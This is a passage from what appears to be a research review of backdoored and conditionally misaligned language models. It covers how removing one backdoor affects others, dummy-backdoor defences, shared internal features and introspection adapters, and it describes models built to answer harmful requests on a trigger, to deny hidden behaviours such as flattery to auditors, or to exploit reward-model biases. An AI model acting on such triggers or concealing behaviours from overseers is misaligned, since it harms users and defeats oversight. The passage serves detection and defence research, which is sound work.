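| Class | Behaviour after the trigger | How the researchers tested for it |
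|---|---|---|
| Language | continues in French, or in German | a program that identifies languages |
| Sentiment | describes something good, or something bad | a sentiment classifier |
| Fixed sentence | writes "MY NAME IS BOB", or the same with "ALICE" | an exact match |
| Letter case | continues in capitals, or in lower case | a check of every letter |

They did this in two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models. In two Gaperon models, the language backdoors were already there from pretraining, so they added only the other six.

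To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1 per cent of the samples and left the rest of the text unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. Each removal started from the same model with all its backdoors. They then tested every trigger on 1,000 new prompts. A control model trained on the same kind of text without triggers kept all its backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the results. The models' scores on three general benchmarks stayed within about two points of the control's.

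Removing one backdoor often weakened others. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Most of these effects were mutual. For example, removing the French backdoor also weakened the letter-case ones.

The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model. They still worked almost all the time after backdoors from other classes were removed, but removing the fixed-sentence backdoors weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor would then disturb components that other backdoors use, while removing the others would not disturb enough of its components to disable it.

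Removing one backdoor also affected backdoors learned at a different stage of training. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either the French or the German backdoor, both learned in pretraining, also removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which was learned later. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors.

Removal spread further when the researchers used a higher learning rate or a larger share of samples containing the trigger. A weak effect in one experiment may therefore reflect a low learning rate or few triggered samples more than separate mechanisms.

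### A distance between two removals

Bouger and colleagues suspected that removing one backdoor suppresses another when both removals change the model in similar ways. To test this, they took prompts containing the trigger for backdoor b and measured how far a removal moved each component, meaning each attention head or MLP. For component ℓ, the shift is

d(ℓ) = average of [1 − cos(h_before, h_after)]

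where h_before and h_after are the component's activations at the last token before and after the removal training. They compare the removal of another backdoor, b′, with the removal of b itself:

distance(b′, b) = Σ |d_b′(ℓ) − d_b(ℓ)|, summed over all components

The *Cross Activation Shift Distance* compares how removing each of two backdoors shifts a model's components on the same prompts, and adds up the absolute differences. Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 on prompts with the French trigger. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 on those prompts, the distance is 0.1. If removing a fixed-sentence backdoor shifts them by 0, 0.5 and 0.1, the distance is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0.

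The researchers compared the distance at each step of every removal with how often trigger b still worked. The rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.96 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The relationship looked like a threshold, with a trigger working as the distance fell, then stopping abruptly once the distance was small enough. For the French backdoor in the larger Llama model, successful removals ended at a distance below 300, on a scale that depends on the model. The removals that left the "BOB" backdoor intact never came close to the distance at which a backdoor fails.

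The correlations are weaker evidence of a common mechanism than they appear. Once any removal makes the French trigger fail, the model continues in English, as it does after the French removal itself. Its later activations on those prompts should then change in similar ways, however the training suppressed the trigger. A small distance could therefore be either a cause or a result of the suppression.

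The measure also ignores the direction of the change. If one removal changes an activation from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and another changes it to (0, −1), both shifts are 1 and the distance is zero, although the two results are opposites. Bouger and colleagues describe the distance as a proxy that does not directly compare the resulting models.

### A dummy backdoor as a defence

Because removing one backdoor can also remove others, a defender might be able to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding their own backdoor, the *dummy*, and then training the model to ignore it. They assumed the defender knows what the original backdoor does but not what triggers it. In most of their experiments, both backdoors made the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse.

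First they measured what each trigger does to the activations. For a trigger t, layer ℓ and a set of prompts x, the *trigger-activated change* is

TAC_ℓ(t) = average over x of [h_ℓ(x with t) − h_ℓ(x)]

The triggers were of three types: an inserted word or random string, a literary style such as that of the Bible or Shakespeare, and a particular sentence structure. For each trigger, the activation at the last token was averaged over 50 prompts, and these averages were compared by cosine similarity. From the middle layers onward, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same type and still 0.6 to 0.8 between triggers of different types.

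Both triggers lead the model to answer a harmful request, so some of this similarity could reflect similar answers. The researchers checked this with 16 prompts and an adversarial suffix, a string optimised to get past a model's refusals without any training. The suffix and the two triggers produced answers with nearly the same meaning, but the changes from the two triggers were more similar to each other than to the change from the suffix. Similar answers therefore don't fully explain the similarity between the triggers. However, the two triggers were trained into the model together, which could also have made their changes more alike.

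The defence worked very well. The table shows how often the unknown trigger got an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the model to refuse plain harmful requests, without a dummy backdoor.

| Type of unknown trigger | No defence | Refusal training only | Dummy added, then removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
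| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

The defence carried over to types of trigger unlike the dummy trigger, which was a single made-up word. Results were similar in Qwen and Mistral models, and when one model contained three unknown backdoors at once. Each figure comes from a single training run and 99 test requests, and any answer without typical refusal phrases counted as a success for the backdoor. Training the model to refuse requests that contain the dummy's word, without first implanting the dummy backdoor, would show whether the defence needs that backdoor.

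The unknown and dummy backdoors were always in the same model. In one version of the experiment they were trained together, as in Bouger's study, and in the other the dummy was added to a model that already had the unknown backdoor. Training may therefore have linked the backdoors in both studies, so neither shows what backdoors trained in separate copies of the model would have in common.

### Backdoors in separate copies

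Mahmoud and colleagues compared separately trained copies of Qwen3-8B, each with a single backdoor. They ran each copy and the clean model on the same triggered prompts, passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, and kept the ten features whose average activation differed most between the two models.

They did this for three backdoors. One made the model answer harmful requests, one locked the model unless the user gave a password, and one made it write a fixed threatening sentence. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three. They then tested these five on four backdoors they had not used to select the features. Three of these backdoors were fine-tuned into copies of the model, and the fourth was written directly into the weights. The table shows how many percentage points the trigger's success rate fell when each feature was suppressed.

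| Feature | Refuses harmless requests | Unsafe advice for one country | Wrong sentiment label (fine-tuned) | Wrong sentiment label (edited weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3459 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 22 |
| 25828 | 100 | 81 | 0 | 5 |
| 33881 | 44 | 79 | 96 | 42 |
| 40485 | 68 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 59906 | 30 | 65 | 0 | 3 |

Feature 33881 comes closest to a common mechanism, since suppressing it weakened all four backdoors. Suppressing feature 25828 eliminated the unwanted refusals but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. The backdoors seem to rely on several features with overlapping uses more than on a single bottleneck.

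With more than 65,000 features to choose from, five are unlikely to recur by chance. But they could recur because almost any fine-tuning changes them, as happened with some activations in the trait experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report results for a harmlessly fine-tuned copy, which could rule this out. They also used school mathematics problems to find the features for both the password and the fixed-sentence backdoors, so those two lists may overlap partly because they came from the same kind of text.

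The features also help to detect the triggers of other backdoors. The researchers trained a small classifier on the ten features from the backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, then applied it to the other backdoors without further training. Its average accuracy, on the same scale as the rebuilt probe's, was between 0.60 and 0.81 in the six models. This average includes the training backdoor and is the better result of two kinds of classifier. It beats the probe in most models but is too low for reliable detection.

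Suppressing the features during training had a stronger effect. In Qwen3-8B, it reduced the success rate of the harmful-request backdoor from 95 to 3 per cent and that of the country backdoor from 89 to 2 per cent. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same in the other five models. Unwanted refusals were harder to prevent, perhaps because models also refuse some requests normally. The two Gemma models were trained with a learning rate ten times lower than usual when the features were suppressed, so some of the reduction there may come from weaker training.

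### Trigger or task

A structure common to several backdoors could be an internal signal that a special condition holds, whatever the trigger, or it could belong to the behaviour that the triggers produce, such as dropping a refusal. Iwahana and colleagues tested this most directly by making the dummy backdoor open the model's answer with an insult, while the unknown backdoor still made the model answer harmful requests. Both triggers were inserted strings, so if the common part were a response to such strings, removing the dummy should have suppressed the unknown backdoor as before.

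| Model | Unknown trigger, before removing the dummy | Unknown trigger, after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 48.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.8% | 83.8% |

The dummy trigger almost disappeared in all three models. Removal spread to triggers of quite different types when the task was the same, but mostly failed to spread to a different task even when the trigger type was the same. What the triggers share therefore seems to belong mainly to the task.

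Models also seem to respond, though more weakly, to triggers in general. One Llama model had learned to answer harmful requests only when they contained a particular random string. Even before the researchers added the dummy, the dummy's trigger word got 33 per cent of harmful requests answered, compared with 5 per cent without a trigger. The model had partly learned to react to any odd string. In models whose unknown trigger was a literary style, the same word worked only 9 per cent of the time.

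Bouger's results are harder to interpret because all eight triggers had the same form. The researchers acknowledge that removal may have taught the models to ignore any three strange words in the middle of a text. That can't fully explain the results, since the fixed-sentence triggers had the same form and kept working. The researchers also tested one pair with different forms, replacing the trigger for positive sentiment with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. A single pair isn't enough to show how much the form matters.

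Most of the effects of four of the five shared features can be explained simply, if the features make a model more willing to comply. Amplifying them unlocked the password-protected model without its password in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, and made another copy answer harmful requests in 44 to 72 per cent. A representation of harmful conduct wouldn't unlock the model, because the password restores normal behaviour. A signal that a trigger is present would, but it should also have started the unwanted refusals in the copy trained to refuse, which these features did at most 11 per cent of the time.

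Feature 25828 shows the reverse pattern. Amplifying it produced refusals 39 per cent of the time but unlocked the password model in only 3 per cent of cases. Suppressing it also stopped the harmful-request backdoor from working, so it isn't simply a refusal feature.

None of the five shared features explains an *inductive backdoor*, in which the model extends a pattern in its training data to cases that the data never covered. Mahmoud and colleagues reproduced one in which the training questions dated 2027 had answers about Israeli food. When a question had that date, the model also favoured Israel in answers on unrelated subjects. The shared features were barely active and did not control this behaviour. Only two other features controlled it, and both respond to Hebrew text or to subjects connected with Israel. A date can be a trigger just as a strange word can, so a general response to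 triggers should have appeared here too.

### Triggers that nobody planned

A model can also acquire a trigger that its developers never chose. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied models that seemed free of emergent misalignment on the usual test questions. Changing the questions to resemble the harmful training data often brought the misalignment back.

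In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. But 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when it was asked for a quick way to make money in the maritime industry instead of in general, and 8.7 per cent were when a question mentioned boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

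They found a larger effect when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat data. Even with 90 per cent insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to the ordinary questions were misaligned. They then added an instruction to write each answer inside a Python string, which resembles the format of the code data. With this instruction, 22.3 per cent of answers were misaligned when the mixture contained 20 per cent insecure code, and 25.0 per cent when it contained 90 per cent.

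Training on the chat data after the insecure code, rather than mixing the two, left a much weaker trigger. After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time with the Python format and about a tenth as often without it. The repair experiments in the previous section may therefore have removed most of the misalignment, but tests without cues from the training data could not have detected the rest.

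These results also qualify the finding that training on insecure code is harmless when the users in the data request it for teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained on that dataset gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 per cent of their answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same prompt. GPT-4o showed almost no effect, with 0.3 per cent of answers misaligned.

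Some developers try to prevent misalignment by *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction during training that explains the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to behave that way without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction can become a trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a system prompt telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without a system prompt, most of the resulting models never or almost never claimed to be Hitler, whereas training without the prompt led to such claims in 31 per cent of answers. When the training prompt was restored, the models trained with it claimed to be Hitler nearly every time.

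Prompts with similar wording also brought out the persona, including one that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. The trigger evidently depends on the prompt's wording as well as its meaning. The effect varied widely between training runs, however. A prompt to be funny when roleplaying brought out the persona in up to 90 per cent of one model's answers and in none of another's.

The trigger was narrower when a model trained on answers it had written itself under the inoculation prompt. After training on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time under the exact training prompt if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6 per cent if another model had written them. After training on its own answers, it gave no misaligned answers under a harmless variant of the prompt or under one that asked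 for correct answers.

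## Whether one prompt can bring out separately trained behaviours

A trained trigger works because the training data paired it with a behaviour. The claim that one prompt can bring out separately trained behaviours is stronger, since that prompt must work across several fine-tunes without having appeared in any of their training data. Researchers could look for such a prompt by asking each model to describe what it learned, or by trying to make each model show it. The two methods can give different results, since a model might describe a behaviour that it shows only after its trigger, or answer that it lacks one that it shows constantly.

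### Describing a behaviour and showing it

Most of the evidence is about whether models can describe their trained behaviours. *Tell me about yourself* (2025), by Betley, Bao and colleagues, found that models fine-tuned on examples that followed an unstated policy could sometimes describe the policy. According to the summary in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained on insecure code can state that the code it writes is insecure, without being trained to describe itself. This ability is unreliable, and it is weakest for behaviours that appear only in response to a narrow trigger, such as the backdoor in the out-of-context experiments.

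A model can also learn a behaviour long before it can describe it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 models to make choices for characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had hidden weights on five attributes, such as noise and price, and the training data contained only the choices. The researchers inferred the weights the model was actually using from its choices, and asked it in a separate conversation to state its weights. They call the correlation between the two sets of weights the model's *faithfulness*.

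After 1,000 training steps, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter model already followed the hidden weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but the faithfulness of its self-reports was only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlation had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although the model had never trained on self-reports. The researchers removed the LoRA's changes layer by layer and found that the model stored the preferences five or six layers earlier after 3,000 steps than after 1,000. They suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it is stored early enough for later layers to put it into words. An experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model supports this. That model reported its preferences badly when the LoRA covered all 40 layers, and markedly better when it covered only the first 10, 15 or 20.

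Atkinson and colleagues then asked whether choosing and reporting use the same parts of the LoRA. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each for one new character, on top of the early and late versions of the model. For every adapter, they estimated how much each part contributed to the choices and to the reports, then compared the two sets of estimates. The average cosine similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, though the two groups' scores overlap. Every faithful adapter was also built on the late version and every unfaithful one on the early version, so other differences between the versions could explain part of the gap. Even so, the results show that a question about a behaviour can fail to bring it out even when the behaviour is in the model's weights.

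### One adapter for many fine-tunes

Training can make models much more reliable at describing what they learned. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 fine-tunes of the same base model, each with a rank-one LoRA. Each fine-tune learned to bring up one topic, such as American basketball, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. The researchers then trained another LoRA, the *reporting adapter*, on 4,660 of these fine-tunes, to make any fine-tune it was added to correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" They tested it on the remaining 100, with a judge model scoring the answers from 1 to 5.

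They repeated the exercise with fine-tunes that had each learned a set of news stories based on a single headline, and the adapter had to recover that headline. The table shows the scores for Qwen3-4B, including those for each adapter on the other kind of fine-tune.

| Reporting adapter | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
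| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter worked almost perfectly on new fine-tunes of its own kind but failed on the other kind. Changing the trigger mattered much less. The topic adapter still scored 4.66 when an invisible space character replaced the secret code. However, an adapter trained to report the code got none of the 100 test cases right in any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model can report a behaviour just by running a version of it, but to report a trigger it would have to work backwards from whatever detects the trigger. The explanation for behaviours matters more to the claim about prompts, because the topic was evidently accessible without the trigger.

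Goel and colleagues blamed the failure to transfer on small and uniform training data. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, followed this up with larger models and more varied fine-tunes. They made 682 in eight categories, including odd habits, backdoors, harmful role-play and simple rules for making decisions. Let M be the base model's weights, Δᵢ the change that gave fine-tune i its behaviour, and A the adapter. Training adjusts A to reduce

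loss(A) = −average of log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)

where x is a general question, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and y is a correct description of what fine-tune i learned. The average runs over fine-tunes and questions. M and Δᵢ stay fixed, so A has to be a single change that leads to a different description with each Δᵢ. In a further stage, the researchers trained the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.

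Without an adapter, Qwen3 models of every size described their behaviour correctly less than 10 per cent of the time. With an adapter that had only the first stage of training, the rate on behaviours left out of that training rose from 37.7 per cent in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 per cent in one with 14 billion. Training the adapter on more categories of fine-tune also helped, raising the rate in the 14-billion-parameter model from 20.5 per cent with one category to 64.4 per cent with seven.

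A harder test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each fine-tuned to have one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing the regulation of AI, and to deny having it. An AI agent chatted with each model, using one extra tool, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right. The agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time with the reporting adapter, 53 per cent with the next-best tool, which used only the model's inputs and outputs, and 44 per cent with the best tool that looked inside the model. The adapter's lead is modest, and some of the agent's success came from its own questions. Used without the agent, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

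Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on a single Llama model that had learned 52 hidden biases, the same kind of model that Kocher and colleagues had examined. Over 100 general questions, the model reported having 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without it. It never stated the biases' shared aim of getting high scores from reward models.

### A common trace or a way of reporting

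One adapter can help many fine-tuned models describe their trained behaviours, including behaviours the adapter was not trained on. The traces of these behaviours must therefore reach the later layers in a format that the same small change can help turn into words. Their content can still differ, just as the instruction "describe this picture" works on both a portrait and a map even if they have nothing else in common.

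Shenoy and colleagues' smallest adapters support this distinction. In Qwen3-14B, adding a single vector at layer 20 raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter. The vector is the same for every fine-tune, so it can't carry information about which behaviour a particular model learned. It can only make the model more likely to express what it learned from the fine-tune. If the unaided rate was again below 10 per cent, the rate with the vector was still less than 24 per cent. A rank-one adapter in a single layer did better, reaching 68.9 per cent of the full adapter's performance.

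These one-layer adapters worked best around the middle of the model and lost effect in later layers. The researchers suggest that the adapters put the model into an "introspection mode", which the remaining layers carry out. This is much like the account of function vectors as references to a procedure the model already has, which here would be a procedure for describing itself. By contrast, the vectors that Bozoukov and colleagues made for two particular behaviours were not interchangeable. Both findings are consistent with models having one general way of reporting and separate representations of what they report.

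Another experiment shows that the adapter can also report behaviour trained into a model before the most recent change to its weights. Shenoy and colleagues used two AuditBench models as new base models, so the hidden behaviour was already present in every fine-tune used to train the adapter. They never trained the adapter to report that behaviour. It still reported the behaviour in 8 and 10 per cent of answers when applied to the two base models, compared with 22 and 26 per cent when the behaviour was added after the adapter was trained. Neither model had ever disclosed the behaviour when questioned directly.

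Some correct reports may be lucky guesses based on the training set. The researchers say that the adapter often reports behaviours the model doesn't have, typically ones like those it trained on, and that this is worst when the model has nothing planted in it. The mix of training examples also affects what the adapter reports. Including fine-tunes with harmless roles in the training set lowered the average rate of correct reports on the misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent.

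The adapter is a change to the weights, learned from hundreds of labelled fine-tunes, rather than a prompt. The questions it helps a model answer are prompts, but without the adapter they failed more than 90 per cent of the time. The right prompt might put a model into the same mode as the single vector does, since prompts produce function vectors, but Shenoy and colleagues did not look for one.

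### Where the shared adapter fails

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested how reliable the shared adapter was. They used eight fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without, and asked each model 100 general questions about itself, repeating each question five times. Their main measure is the share of questions that got at least one correct answer in five tries.

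The adapter's score ranged from 1.00 to 0.00, and similar behaviours could get opposite scores. It scored 1.00 on a model that worked French phrases into its answers when the user included some French, and 0.00 on a model that switched to French after a rare token. It also scored 1.00 on a model that formatted its answers as a computer terminal session after a personal aside, but almost zero on one that turned word-counting tasks into requests for cooperation. When the adapter failed on these models, at least 99 per cent of the answers described a behaviour the model didn't have.

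The two perfect scores may be less impressive than they look. Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed the default split of Shenoy and colleagues' data and found both datasets in the adapter's training portion, although they couldn't confirm that the released adapter had used this split. More importantly, when they retrained the model that inserted French phrases on the same data with different LoRA settings, the shared adapter went from reporting the behaviour almost perfectly to almost never reporting it. A representation of the behaviour itself shouldn't depend so much on those settings, so the adapter seems to have learned to detect traces left by a particular way of fine-tuning.

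They instead train a separate reporting adapter for each model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. They first run the model on its training prompts and on ordinary prompts, and take the difference between the two sets' average activations as a direction for the behaviour. They then train the adapter to keep the model's activations near that direction while it answers general questions about itself. Another term in the loss keeps the model describing the behaviour in plain English rather than performing it. On the same measure, this method averaged 0.66 over the eight models, compared with 0.39 for the shared adapter, and it cut the share of answers that reported invented behaviours from 0.59 to 0.29.

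An adapter with access to the training data might just repeat it. To check, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained new adapters for five versions of the French-switching model, saved at different points in its training. The adapters gave correct reports on at most 8 per cent of questions while the trigger still had little effect, and on more than half once it worked reliably. The data was the same throughout, so the reports depended on what the model had learned. This supports the idea that trained behaviours have readable directions, but each direction came from one model, and the method needs a new adapter for each model.

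Somebody had planted a behaviour in each of these fine-tunes. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues studied side effects instead in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026). They downloaded 213 public fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B and compared each one's compliance with harmful requests in 13 categories with that of its base model. They then asked each fine-tune whether it had become safer or riskier in a category, and by how much. The table shows scores averaged over both base models and several measures of accuracy.

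| Method | New models | New categories | New models and categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 24.8 | 26.1 | 25.6 |
| Most common answer every time | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Fine-tune asked directly | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Simple classifier on activations | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Standard reporting adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| Adapter that sees the fine-tuning change separately | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

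When asked directly, the fine-tunes did worse than random guessing, probably because they tended to give the same wrong answer. An adapter helped a great deal, but in the hardest test the standard one was barely better than always giving the most common answer. The simple classifier did about as well as the adapters, so the adapters may be using information that anyone could read from the activations, rather than any special access the model has to itself. Unlike the classifier, the adapters can also describe what changed in writing.

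Yoshida and colleagues also patched activations between pairs of fine-tuned models, one of which had become safer in some category and the other riskier. They made each model begin its answer with "I became slightly" and compared the probabilities of "safer" and "riskier" as the next word. The largest effects came from late-layer MLPs, specifically from the part of their output that the base model's weights compute. Fine-tuning had changed the inputs to these MLPs, and the base model's weights converted those inputs into a word. This is consistent with the base model already having a reporting procedure. But the experiment has the usual limits of late-layer patching, and it included only pairs of models that had answered correctly under all 50 wordings of the question.

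### Asking for one behaviour and getting another

Fewer experiments test whether a prompt makes a model show a behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention. The closest is in *Behavioral Couplings*, where Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) taught models about three invented characters, each with two unrelated traits. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends.

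Hahm and colleagues call their teaching method *formation fine-tuning*. For each character, a language model wrote 1,000 documents in six styles, including encyclopaedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels. The researchers mixed these with about the same amount of ordinary web text and trained the model to predict the next word, as in pretraining. The training text said that the two traits go together, but it included no conversations in which the model displayed either. Afterwards, the model showed the second trait in none of its answers to test questions.

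They then wrote three system prompts for each character that told the model to show the first trait without mentioning anything related to the second. For example, a model trained on the Ducky documents was told only to explain things as a rubber duck would. When users complained about a friend, it advised against human friendships in 45 per cent of its answers. The next table gives the main results as the share of answers that showed a trait other than the one the researchers prompted or trained.

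| | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for first trait, no documents | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Documents only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Documents, then prompt for first trait | 56% | 47% | 45% |
| Documents, then steering towards first trait (best setting) | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning on a similar but different trait (higher of two) | 9% | 10% | 4% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning on second trait | 100% | 97% | 0% |

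Fine-tuning the model on the first trait, with 1,000 questions and answers, had a similar effect to prompting for it. Across the three characters and two base models, the second trait appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers. It didn't appear if the model had not been trained on the documents, and it rarely appeared if the model had been fine-tuned on a similar trait instead, such as a love of eagles rather than owls. So the effect depends on the particular link in the documents, not on fine-tuning in general.

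The documents made that link explicit. The instructions for writing the Acaciawl documents included the rule that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia. Learning this rule would lead a model to behave much as the results show, and would also explain some of the selectivity, at least for this character.

Two behaviours can also become linked even if no training example contains both. Hahm and colleagues added documents about other characters who shared only the second trait and had a new third one. For example, some documents described entities that love acacia trees and whose favourite city is Gumi, in South Korea. No document mentioned both owls and Gumi, but after fine-tuning on a love of owls, the model named Gumi as its favourite city in every answer. For the other two characters, the third trait appeared in 71 and 64 per cent of answers.

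The internal mechanism is still unknown. A simple overlap between the two traits' directions doesn't explain why steering towards one brings out the other. When the researchers removed the second trait's direction from the first trait's vector and steered again, the second trait still appeared in 70, 80 and 60 per cent of answers at the best settings. Later layers could still convert one trait into the other. The link also isn't always symmetrical. Training Ducky's model to discourage friendships did not make it talk like a rubber duck, perhaps because the training answers were written in an ordinary style.

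These experiments show that a prompt can bring out a behaviour that it doesn't mention and that earlier tests of the model did not reveal. They don't show that separately trained behaviours share a structure. Each experiment used one model, the documents deliberately connected the traits, and the prompt named one of them. The second trait came from facts the model had read, and nobody had trained it as a behaviour before the prompt. Without the documents, asking for one trait never produced the other, as the zeros in the table show.

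Pretraining text may create such links on its own, since it describes many characters whose traits go together. This could partly explain why strengthening one trait changes others, and why prompting for a trait and fine-tuning on it have similar side effects. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether these links form in realistic pretraining data.

### The missing test

No published study appears to show one prompt, absent from all the training data, setting off several unrelated behaviours that researchers trained separately. Among the nearest results, reporting adapters work across many separate fine-tunes, but they need special training and produce descriptions of behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. Hahm and colleagues' prompts produce behaviour, but in models that had learned of a link.

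A direct test could train twelve copies of one base model, each on an unrelated behaviour, such as mentioning birds, recommending risky investments or answering as a computer terminal. Each behaviour should have its own trigger, because a prompt can't set off a behaviour that is always present. The triggers should differ in form, and several writers or models should produce the datasets, mixed with ordinary conversations. Otherwise a common format could link the copies. A thirteenth copy should learn all twelve behaviours, to test the case where "separately trained" means different behaviours within one model.

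The prompt must not hint at any of the behaviours. Researchers could write a few general prompts in advance, such as an instruction to respond in whatever way recent training encouraged. They could also search automatically for a prompt that works on six of the copies, then test it on the other six. Testing on the other six matters because a long enough search might find a prompt that happens to contain a cue for each of the first six behaviours.

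A prompt may also make any model more likely to mention birds, whether or not it was trained to. To allow for this, let r_ji be how often copy j shows behaviour i. The score for behaviour i is

score_i = [r_ii(prompt) − r_ii(neutral)] − average over j ≠ i of [r_ji(prompt) − r_ji(neutral)]

where the other copies j include the base model. Suppose that the prompt raises mentions of birds from 2 to 40 per cent in the copy trained on birds, and from 2 to 7 per cent on average in the others. The score is 38 − 5 = 33 points. The claim predicts a clearly positive score for most behaviours, including those of the six copies that played no part in the search.

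Further controls would deal with less interesting explanations:

- Copies fine-tuned on harmless data in the same formats would show whether the prompt depends on the learned behaviours or only on the effects of fine-tuning.
- Random strings of the same length would show whether any odd input works, as it partly did in one of the backdoored models.
- Checks of refusals and of coherence would show whether the prompt simply weakens the model's chat training. Harmful behaviours might then appear together without sharing anything else.

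The researchers would also need to know which behaviours the base model already had. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) suggests finding out by fine-tuning only a small part of the available parameters. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was already known to express emotional distress under some prompts, and training 5 per cent of these parameters brought this out about as strongly as training all of them. Learning to reply in Greek or to fill answers with references to birds took at least 25 per cent. The Gemma and Qwen models tested had only a few such pre-existing behaviours, so the method's reliability is uncertain. But if one prompt brought out only the behaviours that could be learned by training few parameters, their common structure would probably belong to the base model.

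If a prompt did pass, researchers could average the activation shifts it causes in half of the copies, then ablate that direction in the other half. This should remove all the behaviours, while ablating a comparable control direction should leave them intact. Researchers could also test the original triggers after the ablation. If the behaviours themselves depend on the common direction, the triggers should stop working too. If the triggers still work, the prompt and the triggers produce the behaviours through different mechanisms.

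A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the search might have missed a prompt that works. Including a pair of behaviours linked by documents, as in Hahm and colleagues' experiments, would help. If the search found a prompt that set off the linked pair but none that set off the unrelated behaviours, a weak search alone would be unlikely to explain the failure.
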